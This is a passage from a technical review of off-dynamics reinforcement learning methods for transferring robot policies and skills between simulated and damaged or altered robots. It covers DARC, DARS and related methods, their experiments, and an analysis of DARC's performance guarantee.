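The correction therefore lowers the reward for a command of u = 1 by an average of 2 when σ = 0.5 and 50 when σ = 0.1, and it leaves the reward for a command of zero unchanged.

Suppose that moving the joint earns a task reward equal to u. Without the correction, the policy would send the largest command it can. With the correction, the expected reward is u − u² / (2σ²), which peaks at u = σ². The best command is therefore 0.25 when σ = 0.5 and 0.01 when σ = 0.1. The entropy bonus spreads the commands around that value with a standard deviation of σ. The policy almost stops using the joint, even though the designer never specified which joint would fail.

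The penalty grows without limit as the noise approaches zero. At σ = 0.5, the correction is positive in about 16% of transitions because the noise cancels enough of the movement. At σ = 0.1 this almost never happens. At zero noise the joint cannot move in the target, so Δr is minus infinity for any transition in which it moves.

Low noise also makes small faults look as serious as large ones. If the joint in the target has lost only a tenth of its strength, the two average positions at u = 1 differ by 0.1, and the mean penalty is 0.1² / (2σ²). That is 0.5 at σ = 0.1, but at σ = 0.01 it is 50, the same as the penalty for the dead joint at σ = 0.1. The correction measures how easily the domains can be told apart, which can be very different from how much the fault affects the task.

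Eysenbach and colleagues name this dependence on sufficiently random source dynamics as DARC's main limitation. They propose adding noise to the source or combining several source domains. They also found that DARC worked best when the source robot could complete a task in many ways and only some of those ways were incompatible with the target. An ant can run with less help from one leg, but a robot has no alternative if every possible solution requires the dead joint.

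The standard simulators of the ant and half cheetah compute each next state without randomness, so the exact correction would often be infinite. In practice, the classifiers are smooth functions with noisy inputs, which helps keep their estimates finite. In the one-joint example, adding noise with a standard deviation of 1 to the x′ given to the classifier would cut the average penalty at σ = 0.1 from 50 to about 0.5. Other researchers cap the correction, as in *Localized Dynamics-Aware Domain Adaptation for Off-Dynamics Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which keeps it between −10 and 10 in a version of DARC for recorded data.

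### A wall in a grid and a windy archery range

Eysenbach and colleagues first tested DARC on a small grid, where tables could replace the neural networks. The robot had to get from the top left corner to the bottom left, and an obstacle blocked the direct route only in the target. Ordinary training in the source produced a policy that went straight for the goal and would have hit the obstacle. DARC heavily penalized moves through the blocked cells, so its policy went around them.

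They then used an archery task to show how the correction works with random dynamics. The policy chooses one angle, and the reward is the negative distance between the arrow and the target. The source domain is an outdoor range where the wind usually blows to the right, and the target domain is an indoor range without wind. The best angle is 0.8° to the left outdoors and straight ahead indoors. The corrected reward from the outdoor range peaked close to the best indoor angle.

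For each angle, the plot shows the logarithm of the average of exp(r + Δr), whereas DARC maximises the average corrected reward in training. If the correction is exact, the plotted quantity equals the logarithm of the average of exp(r) in the target, so it has to peak at the correct angle. Eysenbach and colleagues report that plain averages gave no meaningful result, and suggest that the average may be a loose lower bound on the quantity they plotted.

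Outdoors, the wind shifts the arrow by 1 m on average, with a standard deviation of 1 m. Indoors, the average shift is zero and the standard deviation is 0.3 m. The average correction is −9.4 for every angle, because the wind does not depend on where the archer aims. A constant penalty does not change which angle is best, so a policy trained with the average correction would still aim 0.8° to the left.

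The wind therefore poses the same kind of problem as stronger gravity. No action avoids it, so DARC cannot steer the policy towards actions that do.

### Three broken robots and a blocked cheetah

In the main tests, the robot arm, half cheetah and ant each had one broken joint in the target environment that produced zero torque whatever the policy commanded. For each robot, Eysenbach and colleagues chose the joint whose failure put the source-trained policy furthest behind a policy trained on the damaged robot. This left the most room for improvement, so the results don't show how much DARC would help with a randomly chosen joint.

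The arm, called the broken reacher, has seven joints and must bring its hand to a goal within 100 steps. Its reward falls as the distance to the goal and the size of the torques increase. The task follows an experiment in *Planning and Execution using Inaccurate Models with Provable Guarantees* (2020), in which a real PR2 robot had to move an arm with a broken joint. The planner used a model in which the joint worked, but the robot still found a path.

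The fourth task used the healthy half cheetah and added a wall to the target, 3 m behind the starting point. Running backwards is easier to learn, so a policy trained in the source would tend to head for the wall. The task violates DARC's support assumption, which requires every transition possible in the target to be possible in the source, because the cheetah can bounce off the wall only in the target. DARC still did well, probably because the best policy never touches the wall.

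The paper plots return against the number of target transitions, with three random seeds per method, and gives no table of returns. Source-only training fell well short on the wall task, as it did on the broken robots. On three of the four tasks, DARC matched or exceeded the final return of training directly in the target, using between a tenth and a fifth as many target transitions.

Fine-tuning, which continues ordinary training of the source-trained policy in the target, is a more demanding comparison because it also benefits from practice in the source. It did as well as DARC on the broken reacher and broken half cheetah. DARC therefore beat fine-tuning only on the ant and the wall, with three runs of each. Three runs are enough to show a large gap but not to confirm a small one, and the size of the gap is hard to judge without numerical returns.

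Since DARC makes about ten updates for every target transition, part of its advantage over direct training might come from the extra computation. Eysenbach and colleagues checked this by training directly in the target with ten updates per transition, which worked quite well on the reacher but poorly on the harder tasks. They also tested PETS and MBPO, which both learn a model of the target dynamics. PETS uses the model to plan actions, and MBPO uses it to generate extra training data for a policy. Both performed well on the reacher and half cheetah but quite poorly on the ant. This fits the argument that a classifier is easier to learn than a dynamics model when the state has many dimensions.

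The obstacle task used 30 source steps per target step instead of ten. Eysenbach and colleagues saw a large benefit from raising the ratio to 30 and to 100, and they expected that tuning it would also reduce the need for target data on other tasks.

In all four tasks, the source robot could do everything the target robot could, except bounce off the wall. *Off-Dynamics Reinforcement Learning via Domain Adaptation and Reward Augmented Imitation* (2024) found that DARC does much worse when the source robot, rather than the target robot, has the broken joint.

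### Why not weight the samples instead?

The ratio that gives Δr can also be used without changing the reward. Importance weighting multiplies each source transition's influence on training by

P_target(s′ | s, a) / P_source(s′ | s, a) = exp(Δr).

Transitions that are typical of the target then count for more. In the leg example, a successful lift gets a weight of 0.56 and a failed lift a weight of 5. Averaged over source data, training with these weights gives the same result as training on target transitions from the same states and actions. Weighting is closer to the real goal than DARC's penalty, and it could in principle handle the archery range, where the average penalty was the same at every angle.

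Weighting is difficult because the weights can be extremely small or large. For the dead joint with σ = 0.1 and u = 1, a typical transition has a weight of exp(−50), or about 2 × 10⁻²². Practically all the source data for that command disappears from training, and the estimate depends on extremely rare transitions with enormous weights. A weight near zero also removes the only evidence about an action, so the critic may go on overestimating its value. DARC keeps the same transition in the data with a penalty of about 50, so the critic learns that the action is bad.

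Eysenbach and colleagues computed the weights with the same two classifiers and applied these weights to the losses of both the actor and the critic. DARC significantly outperformed this baseline. In a later comparison, *Cross-Domain Policy Adaptation via Value-Guided Data Filtering* limited the weights to between 0.0001 and 1 to keep training stable, but the weighted method still did worse in every environment than the paper's own data-filtering method. A ceiling of 1 prevents very large weights, but it also stops training from favouring the transitions most typical of the target.

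### Removing parts and recording the penalty

To test whether both classifiers are necessary, Eysenbach and colleagues removed the state-action classifier. Performance on the broken reacher dropped considerably, as the calculation with the rare posture would suggest. They also varied the noise in the classifiers' inputs. DARC performed poorly with little or no noise, probably because the classifiers memorised the few target transitions, and also with too much noise, which hides real differences. They used an untuned standard deviation of 1 in all the main experiments. Results on the other tasks supported both conclusions.

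Another experiment recorded the correction Δr while a policy learned to control the reacher. For the first 100,000 steps, the policy trained on the task reward alone. The average correction fell steadily, which means the policy was increasingly using the joint that would be dead in the target, because the task reward did not penalize this. Once the correction was added to the reward, the average began to rise, and after about a million steps it was near zero.

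A value of zero could mean that the policy had stopped relying on the joint, or that the classifiers had failed to detect that it still did. The return in the target began to rise only after DARC switched on the correction, which suggests that the policy had stopped relying on the joint.

### Learning not to fall without a reward for standing

The rules for ending an episode are part of the dynamics, so DARC can also respond when those rules differ between the source and the target. Eysenbach and colleagues tested this with a simulated humanoid whose task reward was always zero. In the source, every episode lasted exactly 300 steps, even if the humanoid fell. In the target, a fall ended the episode. This imitates a robot that practises in a padded room before working somewhere that falls have consequences.

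An episode can continue after a fall only in the source, so the transitions that lead to such a fall receive a negative correction. Since the task reward was zero, this correction was the only incentive to stand rather than fall. The policy trained with DARC stayed upright for nearly the entire episode, while policies trained on the zero reward in either domain fell immediately.

Eysenbach and colleagues point out that they did not design DARC as a safety method. The classifiers can learn about the different endings only from target episodes, so the humanoid presumably had to fall in the target during training. The designer of an expensive robot may want to avoid such falls.

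### Comparing states without actions

DARC was not the first method to train a network to tell the domains apart and then reward behaviour that confuses it. Wulfmeier, Posner and Abbeel (2017), in *Mutual Alignment Transfer Learning*, trained one policy in the simulator and another on the robot at the same time. Their method, MATL, uses a discriminator, a classifier that receives a short sequence of states and estimates which of the two systems produced it. If D is the estimated probability that the sequence came from the simulator, the added rewards are

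simulator policy: −λ log D, robot policy: +λ log D,

where λ sets their weight. Each policy therefore earns more when its states resemble those of the other. The robot policy benefits from the simulator policy's faster progress, and the simulator policy is drawn to practise in states that the robot actually reaches. The simulator policy also gets many extra updates on its task reward alone, because simulated practice is cheap.

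Wulfmeier and colleagues tested MATL between simulators with very different friction, damping and density, and between two physics engines. It was most useful when the target environment gave little feedback. On a one-legged hopper whose only target reward was a penalty for falling, a policy trained directly in the target learned to do little more than stand still, while one trained with MATL learned to move forward. DARC has no separate target policy to guide, because it trains only one policy, entirely in the source.

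MATL's discriminator does not take actions as input. Eysenbach and colleagues showed why this matters with a small grid in which the "up" and "down" actions in one cell had opposite effects in the source and the target. The data came from a policy that chose actions at random, so it moved up from that cell as often as down in both domains, and the sequences of states looked alike. Including the action makes the difference clear, because "up" leads to the cell above in one domain and to the cell below in the other. DARC succeeded in 80% of trials and MATL in none.

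They designed this grid to expose one weakness in MATL, and random actions make it as severe as possible. A trained policy that nearly always chose "up" in that cell would produce different states in the two domains, and MATL could detect the difference. But DARC also outperformed MATL on all four robot tasks, where the policies were trained during the experiment.

### Tests by other researchers

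Later experiments by other groups were less favourable to DARC. In *A Conservative Approach for Few-Shot Transfer in Off-Dynamics Reinforcement Learning* (2023), Daoudi, Prieur and colleagues allowed only five target trajectories, or 1,000 transitions for most robots. They averaged DARC's returns over eight seeds and those in the other two columns over four. The last column shows how much of the gap between source-only and target-only training DARC closed. The minitaur is a small four-legged robot.

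| Change in the target | Source only | DARC | Target only | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half cheetah, broken joint | 1,793 | 2,501 | 5,844 | 17% |
| Minitaur, broken joint | 7.4 | 12.6 | 20.8 | 39% |
| Ant, broken joint | 5,519 | 5,446 | 6,535 | −7% |
| Ant, broken leg | 1,901 | 2,305 | 6,430 | 9% |
| Half cheetah, friction | 1,427 | 3,302 | 9,455 | 23% |
| Half cheetah, heavier body | 3,797 | 4,165 | 11,233 | 5% |
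| Minitaur, more realistic motors | 8.9 | 3.2 | 27.1 | −31% |
| Pendulum, gravity | −1,964 | −3,511 | −406 | −99% |

DARC helped in five of the eight cases but never closed half of the gap. On the broken half cheetah, its gain of about 700 was smaller than the 1,125 standard deviation of the source-only returns. A policy trained with random noise on its actions and no target data scored 3,341 on the same task. But it scored only 3,231 on the ant with a broken joint, much worse than DARC.

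These results do not directly contradict the original ones. The source-trained policy collected the 1,000 transitions in advance, so the classifiers had no target data from the new gaits that DARC later learned. In the original experiments, each new version of the policy collected fresh data in the target. Daoudi and colleagues also used a different learning algorithm, PPO, for the robots. Their results still show that DARC's early success with broken joints depended on more than a few target episodes.

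The worst results came from changes to gravity and motor models, which affect nearly every movement. Daoudi and colleagues suggest that DARC can keep a policy out of regions where the domains differ but cannot handle a slight mismatch everywhere. The archery calculation is consistent with this explanation.

More target data did not always solve the problem. *Cross-Domain Policy Adaptation via Value-Guided Data Filtering* used the original ratio of ten to one, with 100,000 target steps and five seeds. When the target had restricted joints or resized limbs, DARC was competitive in only two environments and failed in the rest. The researchers think the mismatch was too large for DARC's assumptions, because a policy that does well in both domains may not exist. Fine-tuning with the same 100,000 target steps gave promising results and beat the paper's proposed method in two of the eight environments.

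## 2021: skills learned without a reward, tested on broken and attacked bodies

DARC corrects a task reward, so it needs one to start with. A designer may instead want a robot to learn a range of movements before choosing its task. In 2021, Liu and colleagues extended the reward correction to this case. Their method, unsupervised domain adaptation with dynamics-aware rewards (DARS), trains skills in the source without a task reward and steers them towards behaviour that also works in the target.

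### Rewarding behaviour that reveals its code

DARS builds on unsupervised skill discovery, in which the learner computes its own reward. Eysenbach, Gupta and colleagues (2018), in *Diversity is All You Need*, proposed a widely used version called DIAYN. At the start of each episode, the algorithm draws a hidden code z, for example a number from 1 to 10. The policy receives this code along with the state at every step. A second network, the discriminator, receives only the states that the robot reaches and estimates which code the policy had. The reward is

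log q(z | s) − log p(z),

where q is the probability that the discriminator gives to the true code and p is the probability of drawing it. With ten equally likely codes, the reward is 0 when the discriminator does no better than chance, 1.61 when it gives the true code a probability of 50%, and 2.30 when it is certain.

If code 3 happens to make an ant drift slightly left, the discriminator learns to associate the left side with code 3, and the policy then gets more reward for going further left under that code. Under other codes, it gets more reward for going elsewhere. The average reward is a lower bound on the mutual information between codes and states, which measures how well the code can be inferred from the states. DIAYN also includes SAC's entropy bonus, so each skill is as random as it can be while remaining recognisable.

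On the half cheetah, DIAYN produced running in both directions at various speeds, as well as flips and falls. The ant learned to jump and to walk along many curved paths, but never in a straight line. The reward doesn't require skills to be useful, and a small difference in posture is enough to earn it if the discriminator can detect the difference. In a later comparison in *One After Another*, Shafiullah and Pinto (2022) found that DIAYN stopped improving on the ant once its discriminator could identify every skill.

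### Why a skill depends on the dynamics

A code's meaning comes only from the states it led to in training. If code 3 makes a healthy ant turn left, the same torques may make an ant with a disabled joint walk in circles or stay where it is. A controller that selects code 3 to turn left then gets the wrong movement.

Two skills can also become identical. In the single-joint example used earlier to explain DARC, with noise of σ = 0.1, suppose one skill commands +1 and the other −1. In the source, one step moves the joint to about +1 or −1, so the discriminator is almost always right. If the joint is dead in the target, both skills leave it near its starting position, and the discriminator cannot infer the code from that position.

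Fine-tuning in the target could fix this, but unsupervised learning needs a lot of experience because the robot has to discover its goals as well as learn to achieve them. DARS discovers the goals in the source and uses the limited target data to learn which ways of achieving them will transfer.

### Two policies and one combined reward

DARS divides the work between a probing policy, which explores the source and proposes goals, and a goal-conditioned policy, which learns to achieve them. This division comes from GPIM, the method of *Learn Goal-Conditioned Policy with Intrinsic Motivation for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), which trains both policies in a single environment. DARS maximises

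I_source(ω; τ̃) + I_source(g; τ) − β × KL(source, target).

Here, I is mutual information, ω and τ̃ are the probing policy's hidden code and trajectory, g is the goal, and τ is the goal-conditioned policy's trajectory. The KL divergence compares the goals and trajectories that the goal-conditioned policy produces in the two domains. The first two terms favour recognisable behaviour, and the last penalises behaviour that the target dynamics would not reproduce.

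The goal can be the code itself or the final state of the probing policy's run. In either case, the code affects the goal-conditioned policy only through the goal, so the trajectory can't contain more information about the code than about the goal. This lets Liu and colleagues replace I(g; τ) with its lower bound I(ω; τ) and use one discriminator for both policies.

Training repeats these steps:

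1. Draw a code ω and run the probing policy in the source.
2. Train the discriminator to recover ω from the states in that run, and reward the probing policy with log q(ω | s′).
3. Convert the run into a goal and run the goal-conditioned policy in the source. In every tenth round, run it in the target too.
4. Update two domain classifiers on the source and target runs, as in DARC.
5. Train the goal-conditioned policy with SAC on the source runs, using the combined reward.

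Liu and colleagues define Δr as log P_source − log P_target, the reverse of the definition used for DARC, and therefore subtract it. With DARC's sign, the combined reward is

log q(ω | s′) + β Δr.

A command of +1 or −1 to the dead joint gives an average Δr of −50, which becomes −500 at β = 10. Recognisable behaviour can raise the discriminator's term by at most log 2, or 0.69, per step above chance. The policy therefore has to distinguish the two skills by moving a joint that still works.

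DARC is a special case. Its objective compares source trajectories with an ideal distribution for the target. Apart from a constant, this comparison splits into two parts:

KL(source trajectories, ideal for the source) + KL(source trajectories, target trajectories).

The first part expresses the task reward, and the second expresses the mismatch in dynamics. DARS weights the second part by β, so DARC corresponds to β = 1 with a given reward. The 2020 work on DARC left the choice of this weight open.

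### Tests in mazes and on broken robots

Liu and colleagues tested ten pairs of environments, five of them mazes.

| Source | Change in the target |
|---|---|
| Point moving in a maze | Walls appear, lengthen or change position (five pairs) |
| Half cheetah | One joint produces no torque |
| Ant | One joint produces no torque |
| Humanoid | The first three joints are broken, presumably also without torque |
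| Humanoid | A cube hits the body from a fixed direction |
| Simulated Unitree A1 | Real A1 with a disabled left hind leg |

On the half cheetah and ant, skills trained with DARS produced similar velocities on the healthy and broken robots, while DIAYN skills trained on the healthy robots did not carry over. DIAYN uses no information about the broken robots, so the comparison shows that the fault disrupts ordinary skills and that the correction helps. It does not show whether the correction works better than other uses of the same data from the broken robots.

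A second set of tests addressed that question and required the policy to reach a given final state. GPIM trained only in the source did much worse than DARS. With the same number of target steps, DARS also beat GPIM fine-tuned in the target and GPIM trained there with ten times as many updates. Within a million steps, DARS came close to GPIM trained fully in the target. Training the policy on target transitions as well as source ones did not significantly improve the results. The results are curves averaged over four random seeds, so the size of each advantage is hard to judge.

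These tests also included DARC with a hand-written reward, the negative straight-line distance to the goal. DARS and DARC performed about equally well when the source maze had no wall. DARS did better when the source maze had a wall that was longer in the target. A straight-line reward can trap a policy against a wall, since going around it means moving away from the goal at first. The discriminator in DARS had learned from runs that went around the wall, so its reward increased along a route the agent could follow.

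Liu and colleagues tracked the reward along individual paths through this pair of mazes. On one path, the discriminator's reward rose all the way to the goal, but the correction added a severe penalty around the sixth step, where the path crossed a section of wall that exists only in the target maze. The trained policy took a route that was open in both mazes.

They used β = 10 in all the main tests. Higher values generally gave better results, but performance fell at β = 50. In the derivation, the bound on mutual information averages the discriminator's term over the T steps of an episode, while the KL divergence is a sum over those steps. The algorithm sums both, so β = 10 gives the divergence a weight of only 10/T in the derived objective, ignoring discounting. This weight is 0.2 in the mazes, which have 50-step episodes, and 0.05 for the cheetah and ant, which have 200-step episodes.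 The best β may depend on the length of the episode.

### Keeping a humanoid upright

The humanoid tests use a single skill, staying upright. With only one possible skill code, there is no code to infer, so the discriminator becomes an estimate of how common each state is. The reward is then the same as in SMiRL, which Berseth, Geng and colleagues (2019) designed for unstable environments. SMiRL learns which states the robot visits often and rewards it for staying in predictable ones. Balancing can make the future of a constantly disturbed humanoid more predictable, because falls lead to a wide variety of states.

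SMiRL policies trained in the source environment failed to transfer to either the broken humanoid or the one under attack. The humanoid trained with DARS kept an average height of about 1, which indicates standing. Fine-tuning SMiRL with the same number of steps in the target environment gave a less stable result.

The success against the cube is harder to explain than the success with broken joints. No cube hits the humanoid in the source, so the policy never practises recovering from a hit. Suppose a cube hits the target humanoid at 10% of steps. A source transition without a hit is then about 90% as likely in the target, which gives a correction of log 0.9, or −0.11. A posture that a hit barely disturbs would avoid this penalty, so the correction favours bracing, although even at β = 10 the incentive is only about 1 per step. The source humanoid also faced random disturbances, and some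 of its stability may have come from practising against those.

### Three hours on a damaged A1

Liu and colleagues disabled the left hind leg of a real A1 robot. They describe its three joints as having zero torque but also give each a fixed position, so the leg apparently stayed in one pose instead of swinging freely. They then measured how many hours on the robot, including manual resets, each method needed to produce a usable skill.

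| Method | Moving forwards and backwards | Keeping balance |
|---|---|---|
| Training only on the real robot | over 6 | over 6 |
| Training in simulation, then fine-tuning | over 6 | 4 |
| DARS | 3 | 1 |

DARS therefore needed a quarter of the fine-tuning time for balance and less than half for walking. With only one time for each method and task, the variation between runs is unknown. Training directly on a robot has since become faster. In *From Tabula Rasa to Emergent Abilities*, Grillotti, Coiffard and colleagues (2025) trained a repertoire of gaits on an intact A1 with five hours of data. They used a reward for forward speed and a learned model of the dynamics, so their result is not directly comparable, but it suggests that a baseline would be stronger today.

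Liu and colleagues acknowledge that running half-trained skills on a real robot can damage it badly. They suggest learning from existing target recordings instead.

### Skills that suit both mazes

The clearest limitation appeared in a pair of mazes. The source maze had a wall with a gap at the top, while the target maze had gaps at the top and on the left. Every DARS skill used the upper gap, even where a route through the left gap might have been better. The policy trains only in the source maze, which has no left gap, so it can't learn to use one. The resulting skills work in both mazes, but some are not optimal for the target.

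Strictly speaking, this pair violates the support assumption introduced with DARC. Liu and colleagues also see an advantage in the restriction, because a designer could block unsafe behaviour in the source and expect the skills to avoid it in the target.

The opposite problem arises when the probing policy proposes goals that the target robot cannot reach. The discriminator learns entirely from source data, so the target affects how the robot pursues a goal but not which goals it pursues. When Liu and colleagues added a wall that cut the target maze in two, DARS still proposed goals on the far side. When they applied the correction to the probing policy instead of the goal-conditioned one, all the proposed goals moved to the near side. They tested this extension only in simple mazes. It would matter on a damaged robot if, for example, the probing policy proposed a jump that needed the disabled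 leg.

### Keeping old skills when the body changes again

DARS assumes one fixed target, whereas Shafiullah and Pinto kept changing the ant's body, disabling a different leg after every million steps of a ten-million-step run. Off-DADS, a method that trains all its skills in one network, adapted to each new fault but lost the ability to move with earlier ones, and it moved best with the most recent one.

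DISk trains skills one after another, each in its own network, and freezes each skill once it is finished. A new skill earns reward for reaching states far from those of earlier skills and loses reward when its states are inconsistent. Each skill still worked with the same leg disabled as during its training. However, DISk has to train with the fault present, whereas DARS trains almost entirely on the healthy body. The separate networks also cannot share what they learn, which probably explains why DISk did worse than DIAYN and Off-DADS on the half cheetah. To compute the distance between states, DISk used the robot's velocity, a measure chosen by hand.

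In *tinyDSM* (2026), a very small robot updates only the skills that a change has spoiled. After it had learned for about six and a half minutes, the researchers loaded it with an extra 380 g. Two movement skills became much less reliable, which triggered new practice on them, while others were unaffected.

### Preparing skills for many bodies

Ying, Hao and colleagues (2024), in *PEAC*, pre-trained a policy without a task reward on 12 versions of a simulated A1, each with a different disabled joint. A discriminator estimates from recent experience which version the policy is controlling, and the reward is

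log p(e) − log q(e | τ),

where e is the version. The reward is zero when the discriminator guesses at chance and falls to −2.48 when it is certain of the right answer. As in DARC and DARS, the policy benefits from behaviour that looks the same in different dynamics. The average reward equals the negative KL divergence between each body's trajectories and the average over all bodies.

After pre-training, the policy trained on each task with its normal reward. It scored 19.2 at running, against 8.1 for the best alternative, and 10.0 at leaping, against 4.0. The gap was smaller for a tilted walk, at 17.3 against 13.9. The alternatives rewarded only exploration. *Controllability-Aware Unsupervised Skill Discovery* (2023) distinguishes this from learning a set of extended behaviours, so these results don't show how PEAC compares with skill discovery on broken joints.

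Ying and colleagues combined PEAC with DIAYN for other robots, which learned from images and varied in mass or damping. On unseen versions of these robots, the combination scored 622, 556 and 557 in three settings. The exploration method LBS scored 658, 731 and 733 alone, and between 741 and 755 with PEAC. Pre-training across bodies helped, but organising behaviour into skills did not give the best starting point for a new task.

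Mixing data from several bodies can also spoil the skills. In *Zero-Shot Adaptation of Behavioral Foundation Models to Unseen Dynamics*, Bobrin, Zisman and colleagues (2025) studied forward-backward (FB) models, which learn many policies from recordings without rewards. For each code z, the model predicts how much time that code's policy will spend in each future state. When a user later supplies a reward, a formula converts it into a code without further training. If the recordings come from different dynamics and the model cannot tell them apart, it averages the possible futures. For example, if a room's door may be on the left or the right, the resulting policy can be wrong for both layouts.

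To fix this, they add a network that reads a short recording from the current environment and summarises its dynamics as an additional input. A further version also separates the summaries of different dynamics. They tested both on an ant in wind from different directions and on a manipulation task with varying friction. The table gives average scores over five seeds.

| Model | Wind, seen | Wind, unseen | Friction, seen | Friction, unseen |
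|---|---|---|---|---|
| FB | 390 | 250 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| FB with the environment's label | 780 | 50 | 0.95 | 0.00 |
| FB with inferred dynamics | 680 | 550 | 0.60 | 0.45 |
| FB with inferred dynamics and separate codes | 740 | 640 | 0.70 | 0.55 |

A label works well for familiar conditions but is useless for new ones, while the inferred summary transfers because similar winds produce similar summaries. Unlike DARC, this approach can handle a change that no action can avoid, such as wind. However, it needs recordings from many dynamics (16 wind directions for the ant), while DARS needs only one source and one target. It also needs a recording of random actions in the new environment, which could be dangerous for a robot that falls easily.

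Skills can fail to transfer between layouts for a related reason. *Learning Transferable Skills using Goal-Conditioned Bisimulation* (2026) considers skills organised by how many steps separate one state from another. A new wall changes those distances, so the skills suit only the layout where they were learned. The paper proposes making each skill depend only on the state features it needs, so that it behaves alike in places with similar dynamics.

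### Searching a repertoire after the damage

Grillotti and colleagues returned to storing many gaits and searching them after a fault. Their method, URSA, describes each gait by two numbers that a network learns from joint angles and body height, so nobody has to choose the description by hand. It still uses a reward for moving forward and a hand-written definition of safe states. When the A1 robot is damaged, it tries stored gaits using the same kind of search that Cully and colleagues had used on a six-legged robot. With a damaged back left leg, it recovered within eight trials.

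URSA was the best method in five of nine simulated damage conditions and three of five real ones, though the real robot had only two independent runs. It did well in simulation when an upper leg joint failed, but a method with only eight gaits, all close to the best speed, did better when whole legs failed. Grillotti and colleagues attribute part of URSA's weakness to its use of a single network for all gaits, since many of these gaits rely on the same legs. The network also learns variety only in the measurements it receives. If these left out the rear joints, for example, the rear legs would probably show little variety and the robot would be poorly prepared for damage there.

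## What the theorems guarantee and what they assume

DARC and DARS each have a theorem stating that, under certain conditions, the trained policy will do nearly as well in the target as the best policy there. The weak results on some broken robots are consistent with these theorems, because a broken joint often violates the conditions and the bounds are very loose. A separate line of theory guarantees a minimum return in every target within a chosen distance of the source, rather than near-optimal return in one target.

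### The proof for DARC

For a policy π, let J_source(π) and J_target(π) be the expected return plus entropy bonus in each domain. Let D(π) be the KL divergence between the trajectories that π produces in the two domains, with the source first. The no-exploit set contains every policy with D(π) ≤ ε. Eysenbach and colleagues prove that

J_target(π_DARC) ≥ J_target(π*) − 4 R_max √(ε/2).

Here π_DARC is the policy that maximises the corrected reward in the source, π* is the best policy for the target, and R_max is the largest return of any trajectory, including the entropy bonus.

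The proof begins by turning the penalty into a constraint. On average, the reward correction subtracts D(π), so DARC maximises J_source(π) − D(π). Let ε be the divergence of the policy it finds, π_DARC. Every policy in the no-exploit set has a divergence of at most ε, so any with a higher J_source than π_DARC would also have a higher J_source − D. That is impossible because π_DARC maximises J_source − D, so π_DARC has the highest J_source in the set. Eysenbach and colleagues reach the same conclusion through the KKT conditions, the standard test for an optimum under constraints.

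Next, any policy in the set must earn about the same in both domains. The difference between its two expected returns is the sum over all trajectories of

(p_source(τ) − p_target(τ)) × return(τ).

Hölder's inequality bounds the difference between the two expected returns by R_max, the largest absolute return, times the sum of |p_source(τ) − p_target(τ)|. Pinsker's inequality bounds that sum by 2√(D/2), where D is the KL divergence between the two trajectory distributions. If D is at most ε, the expected returns therefore differ by at most 2R_max √(ε/2).

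Now suppose π* is also in the set. In the source, π_DARC does at least as well as π*, and π* does at most 2R_max √(ε/2) worse there than in the target. π_DARC may do worse in the target than in the source by at most the same amount, which gives the total of 4R_max √(ε/2). With ε = 0.02, DARC's policy could fall short of the best one by up to 40% of R_max.

### How small the divergence must be

If returns lie between 0 and R_max, no policy can fall short by more than R_max. The theorem's bound is therefore informative only if 4√(ε/2) is below 1, which requires ε < 1/8. This limit applies to the whole episode, so over 1,000 steps the divergence must average less than 0.000125 per step. If a source robot lifts its leg successfully 90% of the time at every step, the target robot's success rate could drop only to about 89.5%. For the archery range, where every angle had a divergence of 9.4, the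 theorem bounds the loss at 8.7 R_max.

Subtracting R_max/2 from every return in the proof halves the bound, because it halves the largest absolute return without changing the difference between the domains. The limit on ε then rises to 1/2, or 0.0005 per step, which still allows the leg's success rate to drop only to about 89%.

DARC's solution can exceed even this limit in a single step. In the earlier one-joint example, the entropy bonus randomizes the commands enough to produce an average divergence of 0.5 per step.

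For R_max, the paper uses the largest return, but Hölder's inequality needs the largest absolute return. When all rewards are negative, as in a goal-reaching task that penalizes distance, the largest return can be close to zero while the worst is far below it. The proof also counts the entropy bonus as −log π(a | s) for each action taken. With the bell-shaped action distributions common in robot control, very rare actions make this term arbitrarily large, so R_max is infinite. Using the average bonus in each state avoids this second problem if the entropy is bounded.

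### Similar returns do not mean similar trajectories

The proof needs π* to be in the no-exploit set. Eysenbach and colleagues assume the weaker condition that the expected returns of π* in the two domains differ by at most 2R_max √(ε/2), and state that this places π* in the set. The inequalities show that similar trajectories imply similar returns, but the converse doesn't follow, because very different trajectories can earn the same return.

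A choice between two doors shows the problem. Door A leads to one of two rooms, each with a reward of 1. It almost always leads to the left room in the source domain and the right room in the target domain, with a one-in-a-million chance of the other room in each domain. Door B leads to a third room, which has no reward in either domain. Every outcome is possible in both domains, and door A always gives a reward of 1, so the stated assumption holds exactly.

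The average correction for door A is −13.8, because the door nearly always leads to different rooms in the two domains, so DARC chooses it about three times in a million. The best maximum-entropy policy for the target chooses it 73% of the time and earns 1.31, counting entropy, while DARC's policy earns almost nothing. But DARC's policy has a divergence of only about 0.00004, so the theorem would limit the loss to 0.24, far less than the actual loss, even if R_max includes the large entropy bonus for choosing door A so rarely. The theorem is therefore false under the assumption as stated.

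In their theory of DARS, Liu and colleagues avoid this gap by placing the condition directly on the trajectories. They assume that the divergence of the best target policy is at most ε/β, where β is the weight of the correction, and Door A would violate this assumption.

DARC's theorem has a second mismatch, between the policy in its assumption, which has the highest plain return, and the policy it compares DARC with, which has the highest return plus entropy. The two policies can differ greatly on a robot with a dead joint. Commands to that joint do nothing in the target, so the entropy bonus favours spreading them as widely as the torque penalty allows. In the source, the same commands move the joint. If they are spread evenly between −1 and 1 in the one-joint example with σ = 0.1, the divergence is about 17 per step.

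The proof still supports a weaker theorem that assumes nothing about π*. In the target, DARC's policy is at most 4R_max √(ε/2) worse than any other policy in its no-exploit set. For a target with a dead joint, the set can include policies that hardly use the joint, and some of these may run well. When the joint is broken in the source instead, a policy that makes good use of it in the target has a large divergence, so the set excludes that policy. The 2024 paper that found DARC much weaker in this case derives an error bound for a method that adds imitation learning.

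### Dead joints in a simulator without noise

In a simulator without noise, a dead joint violates the support assumption, which requires every transition possible in the target to be possible in the source. If a command of 0.2 puts the healthy and dead joints in different positions, the target's next state has zero probability in the source. The same is true of any other nonzero command that would have moved the healthy joint.

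Moving the joint also brings an infinite penalty, as in the one-joint example at zero noise, so D(π) is infinite for any policy that moves the joint. A policy could avoid the penalty by always sending the joint a command of exactly zero, but when commands are continuous, such a policy has entropy of minus infinity. DARC's exact objective then has no finite value for any policy, and the theorem does not apply. This is the case in the main broken-joint experiments, where the simulators are deterministic. Training can still use the classifiers' finite estimates, but it then optimises a different objective from the theorem's.

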